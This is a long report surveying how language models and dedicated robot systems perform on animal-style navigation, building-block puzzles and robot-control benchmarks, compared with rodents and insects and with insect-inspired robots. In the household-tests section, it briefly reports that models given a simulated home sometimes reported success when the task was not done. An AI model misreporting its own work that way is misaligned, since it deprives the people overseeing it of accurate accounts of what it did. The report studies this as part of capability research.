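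Some tasks lost their main difficulty in the conversion to text. In the real Morris water maze, the platform lies just under the surface of cloudy water, and the animal has to work out its position from landmarks around the room. In the text grid, a symbol marks the platform. Bugaud ran a route-finding program that reads the grid and heads for any visible goal, and it succeeded every time. The star maze's hidden goal also became a visible marker. At least two of the nine tasks can therefore be solved by reading a map, which animals in the real mazes don't have.

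The comparison is also unfair in the other direction. The rodent figures describe animals after several days of training, while the models had no practice in the grids before the test. But the models' training data presumably included a good deal about water mazes and Skinner boxes, and the prompt describes the test as a behavioural experiment.

Then there is the interface. Bugaud varied the settings for the 7-billion Qwen model, with 15 trials per task for each setting:

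| Setting | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Sees last 1 / 3 / 5 / 10 exchanges | 57.0 / 46.7 / 31.1 / 26.7 |
| Chooses up to 1 / 4 / 8 / 16 moves at a time | 28.9 / 51.9 / 45.9 / 20.0 |
| Standard prompt / stripped-down prompt | 46.7 / 35.6 |
| Prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning / gives examples | 31.9 / 29.6 |

Qwen's score ranged from 20 to 57 percent depending on the settings. It did better when it remembered less, apparently because old observations crowded out its own notes. Planning 16 moves without looking hurt its score, as long scripts probably did for the models in the Animal-AI arena. Some of the range is noise, since the standard settings (five exchanges, eight moves, standard prompt) scored 31.1, 45.9 and 46.7 percent in three of the four rows. Bugaud varied the settings only for Qwen, a cheap model, so it is unknown whether Opus 4.7 is as sensitive to them.

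Other experiments confirm that the presentation matters. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), models foraging in a simulated world gathered two to three times as much energy when given coordinates as when given a text map.

It is unclear how much of the rise since 2024 comes from better models and how much from easier tests, because nobody has run the same models through both the 2024 and the 2026 tests. Two comparisons give a rough idea. In SPACE, switching from first-person images to a text map raised GPT-4o's shortcut score by about 20 points. In CheeseBench, switching from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.2 with the same interface raised the average score by 20 points. These scores measure different things, but both effects are large, and a forecaster who compared the Animal-AI results with the CheeseBench results would be combining them. Running Opus 4.7 or a newer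 model through the 2024 arena, with its single images and 30 scripts, would largely separate the two effects.

On average, the strongest models of early 2026 probably perform about as well as trained rodents on text versions of these tasks, which is a real change from 2024. These text results are weak evidence that the models could find their way through an actual maze by sight, and the results with images suggest that they could not.

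### Learning a task by trying things

CheeseBench is supposed to measure learning by trial and error, which Sutton admires in squirrels. Its trials repeat the same small problem, so a lucky success is easy to copy. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two models did in unfamiliar video games that also came without instructions. Opus 4.7, the best model in CheeseBench, finished the first level of one game in 37 actions, but beating a level did not help the models much afterwards. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for the arcade game Breakout and scored zero.

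*BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025) presents building-block puzzles in which a model must use a simulated robot arm to put cubes in given positions so that they stay there. The model receives the exact position of every cube in a table, so weak vision cannot explain its failures. It can also call a ready-made routine to pick up and place a cube. Most of the hard puzzles need an idea that the list of positions does not reveal, such as a counterweight or a temporary support.

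In the 2026 version, Ghugare and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash at their highest reasoning settings. In the better of two set-ups, each model had three attempts at a puzzle and wrote notes on what went wrong. The models averaged over 90 percent on 23 easy puzzles, which mostly require placing cubes in a sensible order, but almost always failed on 27 hard ones. Gemini 3 Flash did best on the hard puzzles, solving two. Opus 4.6, which had beaten the rodent reference in CheeseBench, also failed almost all of them.

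One of the hard puzzles has only three cubes. Two of them must sit side by side on top of the third, like a letter T. Each cube is 4 cm wide, so the centre of each upper cube lies 2 cm from the middle. The lower cube reaches this far from its own middle:

- placed straight: 4 ÷ 2 = 2 cm
- turned by 45 degrees: 4 × √2 ÷ 2 ≈ 2.8 cm

*AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* (Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach, 2026) describes Opus 4.6's attempt at a puzzle in which two cubes must rest on a lower one. If the lower cube is straight, the first upper cube balances exactly on its edge and falls off, but if it is turned, both upper cubes rest safely. The model correctly noted that only half of each upper cube had support. However, it kept placing the cubes the same way, never tried turning the lower one, and eventually settled for two out of three.

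In another puzzle, two cubes have to end up one above the other in mid-air. The solution is to stack them on the ground and lift both at once. Opus 4.6 guessed that there must be an invisible base and planned to check for it in its second attempt, even though cubes it had put there in its first attempt had ended up on the ground.

Ghugare and colleagues think the main problem is a lack of exploration. The models always do what seems most likely to solve the puzzle at once, and hardly ever try something just to see what happens. The notes and videos fit this account, but the T can be solved with geometry alone, before the arm moves, so the models might equally have failed there because they planned badly. Telling a model to spend its whole first attempt on experiments would help separate the two explanations. The sample is also small, with one run per puzzle and at most three attempts. Without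 scores from animals or children, nobody can say what level of animal the hard puzzles correspond to.

The failure still matters for autonomy, more than a missed shortcut does. An agent that has to run for months without help will meet problems that its first idea does not solve, and it would get stuck if it kept repeating that idea. Scores on the hard puzzles also seem to have moved slowly. The 2025 web page for *BuilderBench* already showed puzzles that GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini had failed. Physical goals are still hard for newer models too. Claude Fable 5.2 leads *WorldLeague* (2026) but succeeds on only 13 of its 60 physical tasks.

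A forecaster might prefer BuilderBench to CheeseBench because a test that the best models have already passed can give no further warning. But Ghugare and colleagues expect that developers could raise scores by training models on known solutions. A sudden rise would then mean very little unless the models could also build unpublished structures.

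## General-purpose models in control of robots

In CheeseBench, a model moves a marker around a grid of text. Controlling a robot is harder because the model must work from camera images and sensor readings, and the robot can fall over or get stuck. Berman and colleagues at Anthropic tested several generations of one company's models on the same tasks, which makes their experiments especially useful to forecasters.

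### Twelve models and several bodies

The twelve models came from five developers and used the full range of control interfaces, from setting motor forces to giving high-level commands. The table shows how they did without a ready-made controller.

| Body | Tasks | How far the models got |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, hopping leg, pinball flippers | keep balance, move forward, keep a ball in the air | newer models mostly did better, especially after several attempts |
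| Go2, a robot dog with 12 powered joints | stand up, balance, walk | the best programs kept it balanced for nearly two seconds |
| G1, a humanoid with 29 powered joints | stand up, balance | no model got it to stand up |
| Panda, a fixed arm with seven joints | kitchen jobs such as putting a plate on a stove | 0 to 5.5 percent of attempts succeeded under direct control |

The researchers averaged these results and those for the arm with a ready-made controller into one composite score. The score more than tripled from the weakest model in the study, Claude Opus 4 (0.115), to the strongest, Claude Mythos Preview (0.389). The gains were most consistent where models gave high-level commands. Under direct control, only some new models clearly beat their predecessors. Because the composite mixes pendulums with humanoids, a score of 0.389 does not mean that a model is 39 percent of the way to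 any particular ability.

On the simple tasks, most models did about equally well on their first attempt. Later models pulled ahead because they changed their approach after a failure. But this learning seems to depend on the last few steps. In one experiment with the arm, the researchers cut each trial's history to the first ten turns and the latest six or twelve. Only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse, and some models improved.

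Mythos Preview succeeded in 11 of 200 attempts with the arm, or 5.5 percent, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 10 percent. On a subset of ten tasks, a simple tool raised its success rate by much more than that uncertainty, from 6 to 32 percent, or from 3 to 16 successes in 50 attempts. The tool was a red X that the model could move over the picture from the gripper's camera to find out which object was there and how far away it was.

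Current models are also too slow to balance a legged robot by setting its motors, which would take about 83 commands per second. Even without extended reasoning, they send only one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds, a rate roughly 200 to 400 times too low. At that rate, a real robot would fall over long before the second command, so Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while the model chose its next move. Their direct-control scores for legged robots therefore show what models could do if they were much faster.

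A model can avoid this limit by writing a program that reacts at full speed without waiting for the model. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight coding agents on simulated robots. They ran 54 of the tasks both with pauses and with the clock running continuously. Without pauses, the agents used a program in 97 percent of the attempts sampled. The strongest agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 23 of the 54 tasks with pauses and 17 without, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 10 with pauses and 4 without. Each agent had only one attempt per task and setting, but the three strongest agents all did worse without pauses.

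### Finding the way back

Berman and colleagues also ran eleven navigation tests, which the composite leaves out. The models steered the robot dog through a trained gait controller by setting its forward, sideways and turning speeds, and periodically received a picture from its forward camera. Several of the tests resemble animal experiments:

| Test | What the model has to do | Related animal skill |
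|---|---|---|
| Return home | follow coloured markers along a winding path, then get back to the start after they vanish | path integration |
| Visual search | find a red ball hidden behind barriers in a 12-metre arena | searching without wasted effort |
| Maze | get through an unfamiliar maze with only the forward camera | keeping track of a route |
| Invisible walls | reach a visible goal when unseen walls block the direct path | making detours |
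| Drift detection | patrol four points while hidden errors build up in the robot's movements | noticing and correcting one's own errors |
| Explore and report | roam an arena, then answer questions about its layout | building a cognitive map |

Across all eleven tests, Mythos Preview scored 54.1 out of 100 at its highest reasoning setting, while Opus 4.6 scored between 37.8 and 40.4 depending on the setting. The study includes no animal scores, so these results cannot be matched to a particular species.

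Of the tests, "return home" is the closest to what a foraging animal does. The markers are gone, so the model has to rely on path integration, as many insects do. Opus 4.7 scored 11 points higher than Opus 4.6 on this test, but on "invisible walls" it scored 3 percent, down from 15 percent for Opus 4.6. The overall scores barely changed from Opus 4.5 to 4.7, so a forecaster who tracked only those would have missed both changes.

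The researchers then tried giving the models extra help. A view from behind the robot raised Mythos Preview's overall score by 10.7 points but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3.6, and a coloured overlay showing depth had little or no effect. Only a compass, which gave the robot's heading in degrees as text, helped in every configuration.

Basic geometry explains why heading matters so much. Suppose the robot walks 10 metres in a straight line while the model is wrong about its direction by 15 degrees. The model's estimate of the robot's position will then be off by

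2 × 10 m × sin(7.5°) ≈ 2.6 m

If the model gets the direction right but the distance wrong by 5 percent, its estimate is off by only half a metre. An error in heading also carries over into every later stretch of the walk until something corrects it.

*MetaSpace* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness by checking whether agents' statements about space were consistent. For instance, an agent that puts A east of B and B east of C should also put A east of C. Six agents averaged between 0.44 and 0.52, compared with 0.96 for people. The agents scored below 0.38 on direction but mostly above 0.5 on sizes and distances.

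A robot with a compass is arguably a fairer comparison with a honey bee than a robot without one, because the bee gets its heading from polarised light and does not have to work it out from a series of pictures.

On the physical Go2, no model completed the loop around the office corridors, whatever help the researchers gave it. Sometimes a model walked past an opening where it should have turned, or misjudged itself to be well inside a corridor it had not yet entered and turned again. Sometimes a model turned too far or not far enough, lost track of its position and went back the way it had come. In another test, Grok 4.1 Fast sent the robot charging at its target's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped it. These trials were informal and the models are now several releases old, so the results are better evidence of what goes wrong than of what the newest models can do.

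Practice helped only on easy routes. In one test, the model received a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write out every movement before the robot started. Mythos Preview did well after one practice run. On a longer course, neither it nor Opus 4.7 reached the end, even after twenty practice runs, so the models had probably learned one sequence of movements rather than how to plan a route.

### Project Fetch and the drone

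Some of the most impressive robot results involve very little control of a body. In August 2025, two teams of Anthropic researchers, eight people in all and none of them robotics experts, tried to program robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude took about half as long as the team without it. Claude Opus 4.1, the model that team used, could not do the work alone and got stuck connecting to the robot.

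Less than a year later, in the second *Project Fetch* report, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave Opus 4.7 most of the same tasks. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands, but did not otherwise help. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the team without it took 361. Opus 4.7 completed all four in an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials. On a list of five tasks, it took 12 minutes, compared with 264 for the team with Claude, and wrote about a tenth as much code.

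These tasks included connecting to the robot's camera and laser scanner and writing a program to recognise the ball. They are mostly software tasks, in which the model can read an error message and try again. Opus 4.7 was much worse at fetching. It could get the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. The human teams' programs had also failed at this, although people using a handheld controller could nudge the ball back after some practice. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked, so the robot was capable of the task.

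Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* divides a similar problem into parts. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had models write software for a drone that finds a particular person in an office and follows them. The software has to do five things:

1. Build a 3D model of the office from videos and turn it into a map of obstacles.
2. Work out the drone's position from its camera.
3. Plan and fly a route between rooms.
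4. Recognise the person from a photo.
5. Keep the person in view while following.

The standard for each part was a reference program that Andon Labs' staff wrote with the help of coding agents. In its best runs, Claude Fable 5 met that standard on every part except the first, where models reached about 47 percent of it. On the real drone, Fable 5 followed a person more closely than the reference program did. But mistakes in its model of the office carried over into later steps, and it flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

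This is one of the better arguments for breaking tasks into parts when using them as warnings. A test of the whole mission would have shown repeated failure, then perhaps sudden success once models could map the office. The scores on the parts show how close models are to that success. Andon Labs also found that models' average runs trail their best runs by about six months. If that lag holds, a forecaster could use a first success to predict when models will succeed reliably, although the estimate comes from one benchmark in one office.

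### Household tests

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), also from Andon Labs, put models in control of a small wheeled robot with a working map and automatic obstacle avoidance. The robot's job was to deliver butter to someone in an office. Each model attempted each of six tasks five times, and three people did the same tasks by remote control. The table gives the percentage of runs completed.

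| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Work out which bag holds the butter | 40 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Notice that the person has moved, and ask where they are | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait until the person has taken the butter | 20 | 20 | 20 | 67 |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
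| Do the whole delivery | 40 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| *Average* | *40* | *37* | *30* | *95* |

All these models are more than a year old, so the totals are weak evidence about current ones, and the reasons for failure are more useful. Models planning a long route often picked points on a straight line to the target, ignoring the walls. Opus 4.1 succeeded in three of five attempts at this task, but Sharrock and colleagues attribute this to luck, because the robot sometimes drifted round the corner after repeated failures. Opus 4.1 also became disoriented while turning to look at the packages and gave up, even though it had tentatively identified the right bag.

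Success rates can be a poor guide to the quality of a model's approach, since a partly correct approach can fail often and a bad one can succeed often. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) gives an example using a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle also used to study problem-solving in animals. This one had two sliding bars and two levers, some of which blocked others. OpenAI's o1 told a robot arm which part to move and had 20 moves to free the last lever. It succeeded in 8 of 10 trials whether it received ordinary images, images with depth, or an exact description of every part's position. A simple strategy based on how people solve such puzzles succeeded every time.

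o1 usually needed more moves with the exact description than with ordinary images. To find out why, the researchers gave another model, GPT-4o, a simulated lockbox and sometimes told it the opposite of what its last move had done. GPT-4o succeeded in 23 percent of trials when all the reports were accurate and in about 66 percent when 40 percent of them were false. It repeated the same series of moves more often with accurate reports, and false ones seem to have helped it break out of these loops. In BuilderBench, the much newer Opus 4.6 also kept repeating an idea that had failed, so the problem may not be limited to old models. A better sensor could lower a model's score on a test like this without making the model less able.

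*HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a Meta project, was designed to remove motor skill from the test altogether. Every half second, the model chooses a simple action, such as walking a short distance, turning by some angle or sitting down. Other software turns the choice into realistic movement and keeps the simulated body balanced. Walls still block the body, and loose objects move when it bumps into them. The model has to find an object in a house, walk up to it and, in about half of the 1,218 episodes, sit on it.

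Gemini 3.1 did best of the nine models. It found the object in 64.9 percent of episodes and stopped within 20 centimetres in 42.4 percent, but it sat down in only 16.8 percent of the episodes that required sitting. Across all the models, 68 percent of the episodes in which a model found the object ended without a proper arrival. In about a third of these failures, the model kept issuing movement commands when the body had already arrived or was stuck against something. In nearly another third, the model signalled that it had arrived when it was still too far away. When models reached a seat but failed to sit on it, the most common cause was sitting down where there was nothing to sit on.

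Siyao and colleagues conclude that models recognise objects well but lose track of their own bodies. The office loop and the usefulness of the compass are consistent with this. However, the models had no sense of touch or of their own posture, both of which even insects have, so the experiment cannot show how much of the problem a collision signal would remove.

Some models also misjudge whether they have completed a task when they don't have to interpret images. *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz et al., 2026) gave language models text descriptions of a simulated home and ready-made commands for moving, grasping and placing objects. The models could complete structured tasks, such as putting things away on a shelf, but sometimes reported success when the task was not done.

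### Dedicated robot models

Robot makers usually use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, rather than leave every movement to a general-purpose model. A language model often does the planning. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models are among the best known. In July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a version that controls a humanoid's whole body and lets robots work as a team. *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) noted that its dexterity still lagged.

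Its successor followed on November 10, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls it the company's most capable model of this kind. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports some of the company's results. Success rates rose from an earlier model's 0 percent to 93 percent at closing a toolbox, from 29 to 75 percent at taking down a hanging cup, and from 0 to 52 percent at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

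The company also reported 96 percent success in a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, where a humanoid picked metal brackets from bins and placed them in containers in the right order. 凤凰网 (2026), in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, notes that Google did not disclose the number or length of the trials. If the figure applies to each bracket, the chance of handling 50 in a row without a mistake is 0.96^50, or about 13 percent. The result also came from two models working together, one following the overall job and the other moving the arms and hands.

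Berman and colleagues tested MolmoAct, a dedicated robot model from another developer, on the kitchen tasks. On the 40 standard tasks, MolmoAct did better alone than when any general-purpose model supervised it and could change its movements. Mythos Preview reduced MolmoAct's performance more than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did, because it overruled the robot model's good suggestions too often.

The researchers then created three new tasks in familiar scenes, and MolmoAct could not complete any of them alone. With Mythos Preview directing it, the pair completed a significant share. The general-purpose model therefore hindered performance on familiar tasks but helped on new ones. A forecaster who tested either model alone would have underestimated the pair on the new tasks, which are more relevant to autonomy.

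According to an Anthropic index cited by Anthropic and Andon Labs, robots can already do three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, mostly in limited settings, but they are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3 percent of them. Robot skill could therefore rise steadily for some time before it changes who does the work.

### Scaling

If robot skill improved predictably with the size of a model or the amount of training data, forecasters could extend the curve. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024) applies to robots an approach that has worked well for language models. It uses a power law:

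loss = a · N^(−b)

Loss measures how far a model's predictions are from the right answers. N is the number of adjustable weights, the amount of training data, or the amount of computing used in training. The constant a sets the starting level, and the exponent b determines how quickly loss falls as N grows.

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss falls roughly as D^(−b), where D is the amount of training text and b is about 0.1. At b = 0.1, ten times as much data cuts the loss by 21 percent (10^(−0.1) ≈ 0.79), and halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.1) = 1,024 times as much. At b = 0.3, about ten times as much data would halve it. The difference is especially important in robotics, because developers have to collect much of the data with real robots instead of downloading it.

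How much a lower loss improves task completion depends partly on the length of the task. Suppose a robot makes a fatal mistake on 10 percent of steps, and mistakes are independent. It then completes a 20-step task about 12 percent of the time (0.9^20). If the error rate falls to 5 percent, the success rate triples to about 36 percent, and at 2.5 percent it reaches about 60 percent. On a one-step task, the same improvements would raise success only from 90 to 97.5 percent, so progress that looks sudden on long tasks can look slow on short ones.

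Real robots can do better or worse than this model predicts. They can recover from some mistakes, as an arm does when it misses an object and reaches again. But training loss usually measures how closely the trained model's predictions match recorded data, and a robot that matches a recording almost perfectly until the last centimetre can still drop the cup.

Outsiders cannot fit such a curve to the leading general-purpose models because developers do not publish the models' sizes. Among the open models in HumanCLAW, size explains very little of the difference in performance. Five models with 27 to 38 billion weights reached the object in between 0.8 and 28.7 percent of episodes. The best of them, Gemma 4 with 31 billion, beat both GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 at every stage. CheeseBench also found that open models did not improve steadily with size.

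Berman and colleagues found that letting models reason longer during a task made little difference to most results. Mythos Preview was an exception in navigation, where its score rose from 40.2 at a low reasoning setting to 54.1 at the highest.

Training aimed at robots has not always helped. In Butter-Bench, Google's Gemini ER 1.5, which was tuned for reasoning about the physical world, averaged 27 percent, while the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 40 percent. The comparison is weak because the gap is only four successes in 30 runs and the tuned model may descend from the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ilie and colleagues report that Anthropic made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics, and they attribute the gains in Project Fetch to general scaling. If so, models' robot scores will tend to rise with their other abilities, which supports the correlation reading but makes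 it harder for those scores to add anything to a forecast.

### What "the model's level" can mean

Each of these scores measures the combined performance of a model, a body and the software connecting them. The table compares results for the same model under different conditions.

| Model | Test | Change in conditions | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | ten kitchen tasks | movable X that reports objects and distances | 6 → 32 |
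| Gemma 4 31B | reaching an object in HumanCLAW | no second check of each proposed move | 27 → 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 456 tasks in *Embodied First Exam* | Anthropic's agent software instead of OpenAI's | 34 → 22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 391 of those tasks | full access to the simulator instead of sensors only | 30 → 77 |

Wang and colleagues looked more closely at the last of these gaps. In the version with sensors only, GPT-6 Astra gets roughly what a real robot would have, and usually cannot start again after a mistake. With full access, it can read the exact state of the simulation and restart as often as it likes. The researchers added these advantages separately in a new set of runs:

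- sensors only: 28 percent
- exact positions of all objects: 45 percent
- unlimited restarts: 53 percent
- both: 68 percent

Restarts helped more than perfect information about the objects. Some restarts returned to a saved state, so the agent could retry a difficult step without repeating the rest of the task. This is possible when training a robot in simulation, but not for a physical robot that drops a glass or an animal that meets a predator. Success with unlimited restarts is good evidence that a model can eventually find a solution, but much weaker evidence that it can look after itself.

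The right test conditions therefore depend on what the test is meant to measure. To measure progress between generations of models, testers should keep the body, tools and number of attempts fixed, as Berman and colleagues mostly did. Otherwise, they may attribute gains to the model that came from a better tool, such as an improved cursor. To judge what a system could do in the world, they should give it the best tools and controllers that a determined user could obtain, but no restarts that would be impossible in real use. The results can be very different, so a low score in the first kind of test does not rule out a high score in the second.

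A comparison with an animal needs even more detail. Anyone describing a robot as "rat-level at returning home" would have to specify where its gait came from, whether it had a compass, whether the environment was paused while the model computed, and how many attempts were allowed. If the robot had a trained gait and a compass, the claim would be only about the model's ability to choose a route, though that could still matter a great deal for autonomy.

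This dependence on the interface also limits the scores' usefulness as a warning of sudden gains. An engineer can add a compass in an afternoon, and another company can supply a better robot controller without any change to the model. If a system's score can jump by 20 or 30 points in this way, slow progress over several generations of models is weak evidence that the next rise will be slow.

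## Robots and simulated creatures built to match insects and rodents

A small drone can find its way back to its starting point using a neural network of 3.4 kilobytes, about as much memory as a page of plain text. Large language models still struggle to guide a robot through the same task. Desert ants and honeybees are known for this skill, and if a machine this simple can come close to them, insect-level skill at one task can exist without general intelligence or any danger. Researchers have also built simulated flies and rats that move much like real ones, and in 2026 several teams tried to control a fly's body using a map of an animal's nerve wiring.

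### Adding up a journey

A foraging ant may take a long, winding path to food and then run almost straight home. It does this by path integration, which biologists have also documented in beetles, cockroaches, crabs and spiders, according to *Route retracing*, a study of trail-following ants. The ant keeps a running total of how far it has moved in each direction. Suppose it makes this trip:

| Leg | Heading | Distance | Change east | Change north |
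|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | north | 40 m | 0 | +40 m |
| 2 | east | 40 m | +40 m | 0 |
| 3 | south | 10 m | 0 | −10 m |
| *Total* | | *90 m* | *+40 m* | *+30 m* |

The ant is now 40 metres east and 30 metres north of its nest. Reversing both directions puts the nest 40 metres west and 30 metres south, a straight-line distance of √(40² + 30²) = 50 metres. The ant only has to remember the running total, so a trip with a hundred legs takes no more memory than a trip with three.

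A compass error matters only if it changes during the trip. A constant error of 5 degrees does no harm, because the error on the way out cancels the error on the way back. But if this ant's sense of direction shifts by 5 degrees just as it turns for home, it will miss the nest by about 4.4 metres (by the same geometry as for the robot dog), a long way for an animal about a centimetre long.

Errors can also build up when a robot tracks its heading with a gyroscope, as many do. A gyroscope measures turning, so each error carries over into every later step. A compass takes a fresh reading each time, so its random errors largely cancel out. The next table compares two hypothetical sensors on a straight walk. The gyroscope's heading drifts by a random half a degree per metre, while the compass makes a new random error of 5 degrees every metre.

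| Distance | Typical sideways error with gyroscope | With compass |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 1.8 m | 0.6 m |
| 500 m | 56 m | 2.0 m |

Making a trip ten times as long multiplies the gyroscope's error by about 32 and the compass's by about 3, so even a poor compass helps a lot on long trips.

Insects appear to have a brain circuit for this arithmetic. *Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation* describes a model of it based on the anatomy of the bee brain. Neurons in a region called the central complex represent the bee's heading along eight axes, 45 degrees apart. Another group of neurons adds up the bee's speed, adjusted for its heading. In simplified form, each axis accumulates:

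distance × cos(heading − direction of axis)

For the ant's trip above, the totals would be 30 on the north axis, 49.5 on the north-east, 40 on the east and 7 on the south-east. The four opposite axes would have the same totals with negative signs. The peak lies close to the ant's true direction from the nest, and the height of the pattern gives the distance.

The same circuit might support more than homing. *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation* (Le Moël, Stone and colleagues, 2019) showed that small additions to the model would let an insect remember the way to several food sites and take new shortcuts between them. These additions are hypothetical but consistent with what biologists know about the neurons.

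Errors in path integration keep growing, so insects also need a way to correct them. Near the nest they rely on view-based homing, in which they compare what they see with views they have learned. Honeybees learn these views on short flights around the hive before they start foraging. Biologists understand view-based homing less well than path integration. Many models place the memory of these views in the mushroom body, a part of the insect brain involved in learning. In *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex*, Goulard, Heinze and Webb (2023) suggest how the two methods could work together. In their simulations, the position estimate from path integration helped an insect keep heading for a target that it could sense only now and then.

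### Robots that go home like insects

AntBot, a six-legged robot weighing 2.3 kg, copies the desert ant's path integration. Its light sensors have a total of 14 pixels (Dupeyroux, Serres and Viollet, *AntBot*, 2019). Two form a compass that reads the polarisation of ultraviolet light from the sky, and the other 12 measure how quickly the ground moves past. The robot also counts its steps. Dupeyroux and colleagues compared five versions of path integration, each using a different combination of these signals, over 130 homing trials. The version that used all the signals had an average error of 0.67 percent of the distance travelled.

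AntBot's homing error was about 9 centimetres on a typical trip of 14 metres. The trade magazine New Electronics reported a precision of "up to 1 cm" in *Why the desert ant?*, which can only be the best case. The compass worked well even in poor weather, with a median error of 0.02 degrees under light cloud and 0.59 degrees under an overcast sky, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Robot attempts to navigate as well as a tiny desert ant*. But many desert ants travel much farther than 14 metres, and AntBot had no memory of views that it could use to correct its position at the end of a trip.

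A drone system called Bee-Nav has both. Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights*, describe how it works:

1. The drone makes a short learning flight around its starting point and takes pictures in all directions. For each picture, path integration supplies the direction and distance home.
2. A small neural network learns to predict that direction and distance from the picture alone.
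3. The drone flies off to do its job, keeping track of its position by path integration.
4. It flies straight back to where path integration puts its home, which may be several metres off.
5. The network takes over and guides it the rest of the way.

The network doesn't have to be very accurate. If its estimate of the home direction is off by 40 degrees, each step still brings the drone closer to home by about three-quarters of the step's length (cos 40° ≈ 0.77). The drone makes progress as long as the error stays below 90 degrees. In simulated forests, the network always got the drone home from inside the area it had learned, and sometimes from 2.5 times as far out. In most failures, the drone got stuck near trees that blocked its view.

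Ou and colleagues also calculated how large the learned area has to be. With the drone's own sensors, catching 99 percent of returning flights requires a learned area covering 3.84 percent of the total flight area, or a circle with about a fifth of its radius. With a compass and more precise path integration, 0.24 percent would be enough. Based on rough estimates of real insects' accuracy, honeybees would need 3.4 percent and desert ants 7.6 percent. By this measure, the drone keeps track of its position about as well as a honeybee and better than a desert ant.

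The table compares the memory requirements with those of other small robots that Ou and colleagues cite.

| Robot | Memory for navigation | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny drone that builds a map | 500 kB | area of 4 × 5 m | navigates within the area |
| Outdoor robot with a network based on the mushroom body | 9 kB | up to 18 m | finds home by sight |
| Bee-Nav, smaller network | 3.4 kB | flights of 30–110 m | home in all flights |
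| Bee-Nav, larger network | 42 kB | flights of 200–600 m | home in about 70% |

Precise maps of even small spaces take up hundreds of megabytes. On its longest flights, the Bee-Nav drone got home on four of five attempts in light wind and two of four in strong wind. Gusts tilted its camera, and glare from the sun interfered with the network.

Ou and colleagues trained the drone's network mostly on a laptop after the learning flight, although training on board also worked in a small arena. They put objects on the ground at the large outdoor site because it had few landmarks. The system can learn only one home, and it cannot yet recognise a charging station and land on it. It also doesn't build a cognitive map, so it cannot plan a shortcut between two places. *Emergent Control of Ant Learning Walks in a Mobile Robot* (2026) applies the learning walks of ants to wheeled or legged robots that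 must learn the surroundings of their home.

Nobody has tested bees or ants on the drone's course, so calling the drone "bee-level" in a strict sense would be an overstatement. But over about a hundred metres in calm conditions, with good landmarks, it does the same job as the insects with similar accuracy. The network that recognises home is too small to do anything else of interest.

### Simulated flies and rats

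Besides navigating, an insect has to coordinate its legs and wings, and simulated animals now do this well. The review *Embodied sensorimotor control* notes that an agent that learns to move only by exploring can end up with an unnatural gait. Researchers therefore often train simulated animals to imitate recordings of real ones.

Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, built a simulated female fruit fly from microscope images. The model has 67 body parts, sticky feet and 102 independent ways to move. They used reinforcement learning to train one neural network to walk and another to fly. The walking network learned from about 64 minutes of recordings of real flies, and the flight network from 43 seconds. The flight network had a built-in wing-beat pattern taken from hovering flies and only had to learn small changes to it.

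On new flight paths, the simulated fly typically stayed within a quarter of a millimetre of the real fly's position. When walking, it kept at least three legs on the ground, as real flies do, and turned by taking shorter steps on the inside of the curve. Another network learned to steer by sight, using two eyes of 32 × 32 pixels each. It could hold a steady height above bumpy ground and fly through a winding trench without touching the walls.

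However, the fly follows a steering command or a reward that the researchers chose. Its legs are locked during flight and its wings during walking, so it cannot take off or land. It also has motors in its joints instead of muscles. Another virtual fly, NeuroMechFly, is based on an X-ray scan and can walk, groom itself and respond to sights and smells. *Musculoskeletal simulation of limb movement biomechanics in Drosophila melanogaster* (2025) adds detailed leg muscles to it, because earlier leg models were not accurate enough to show how a fly's nerves coordinate its muscles.

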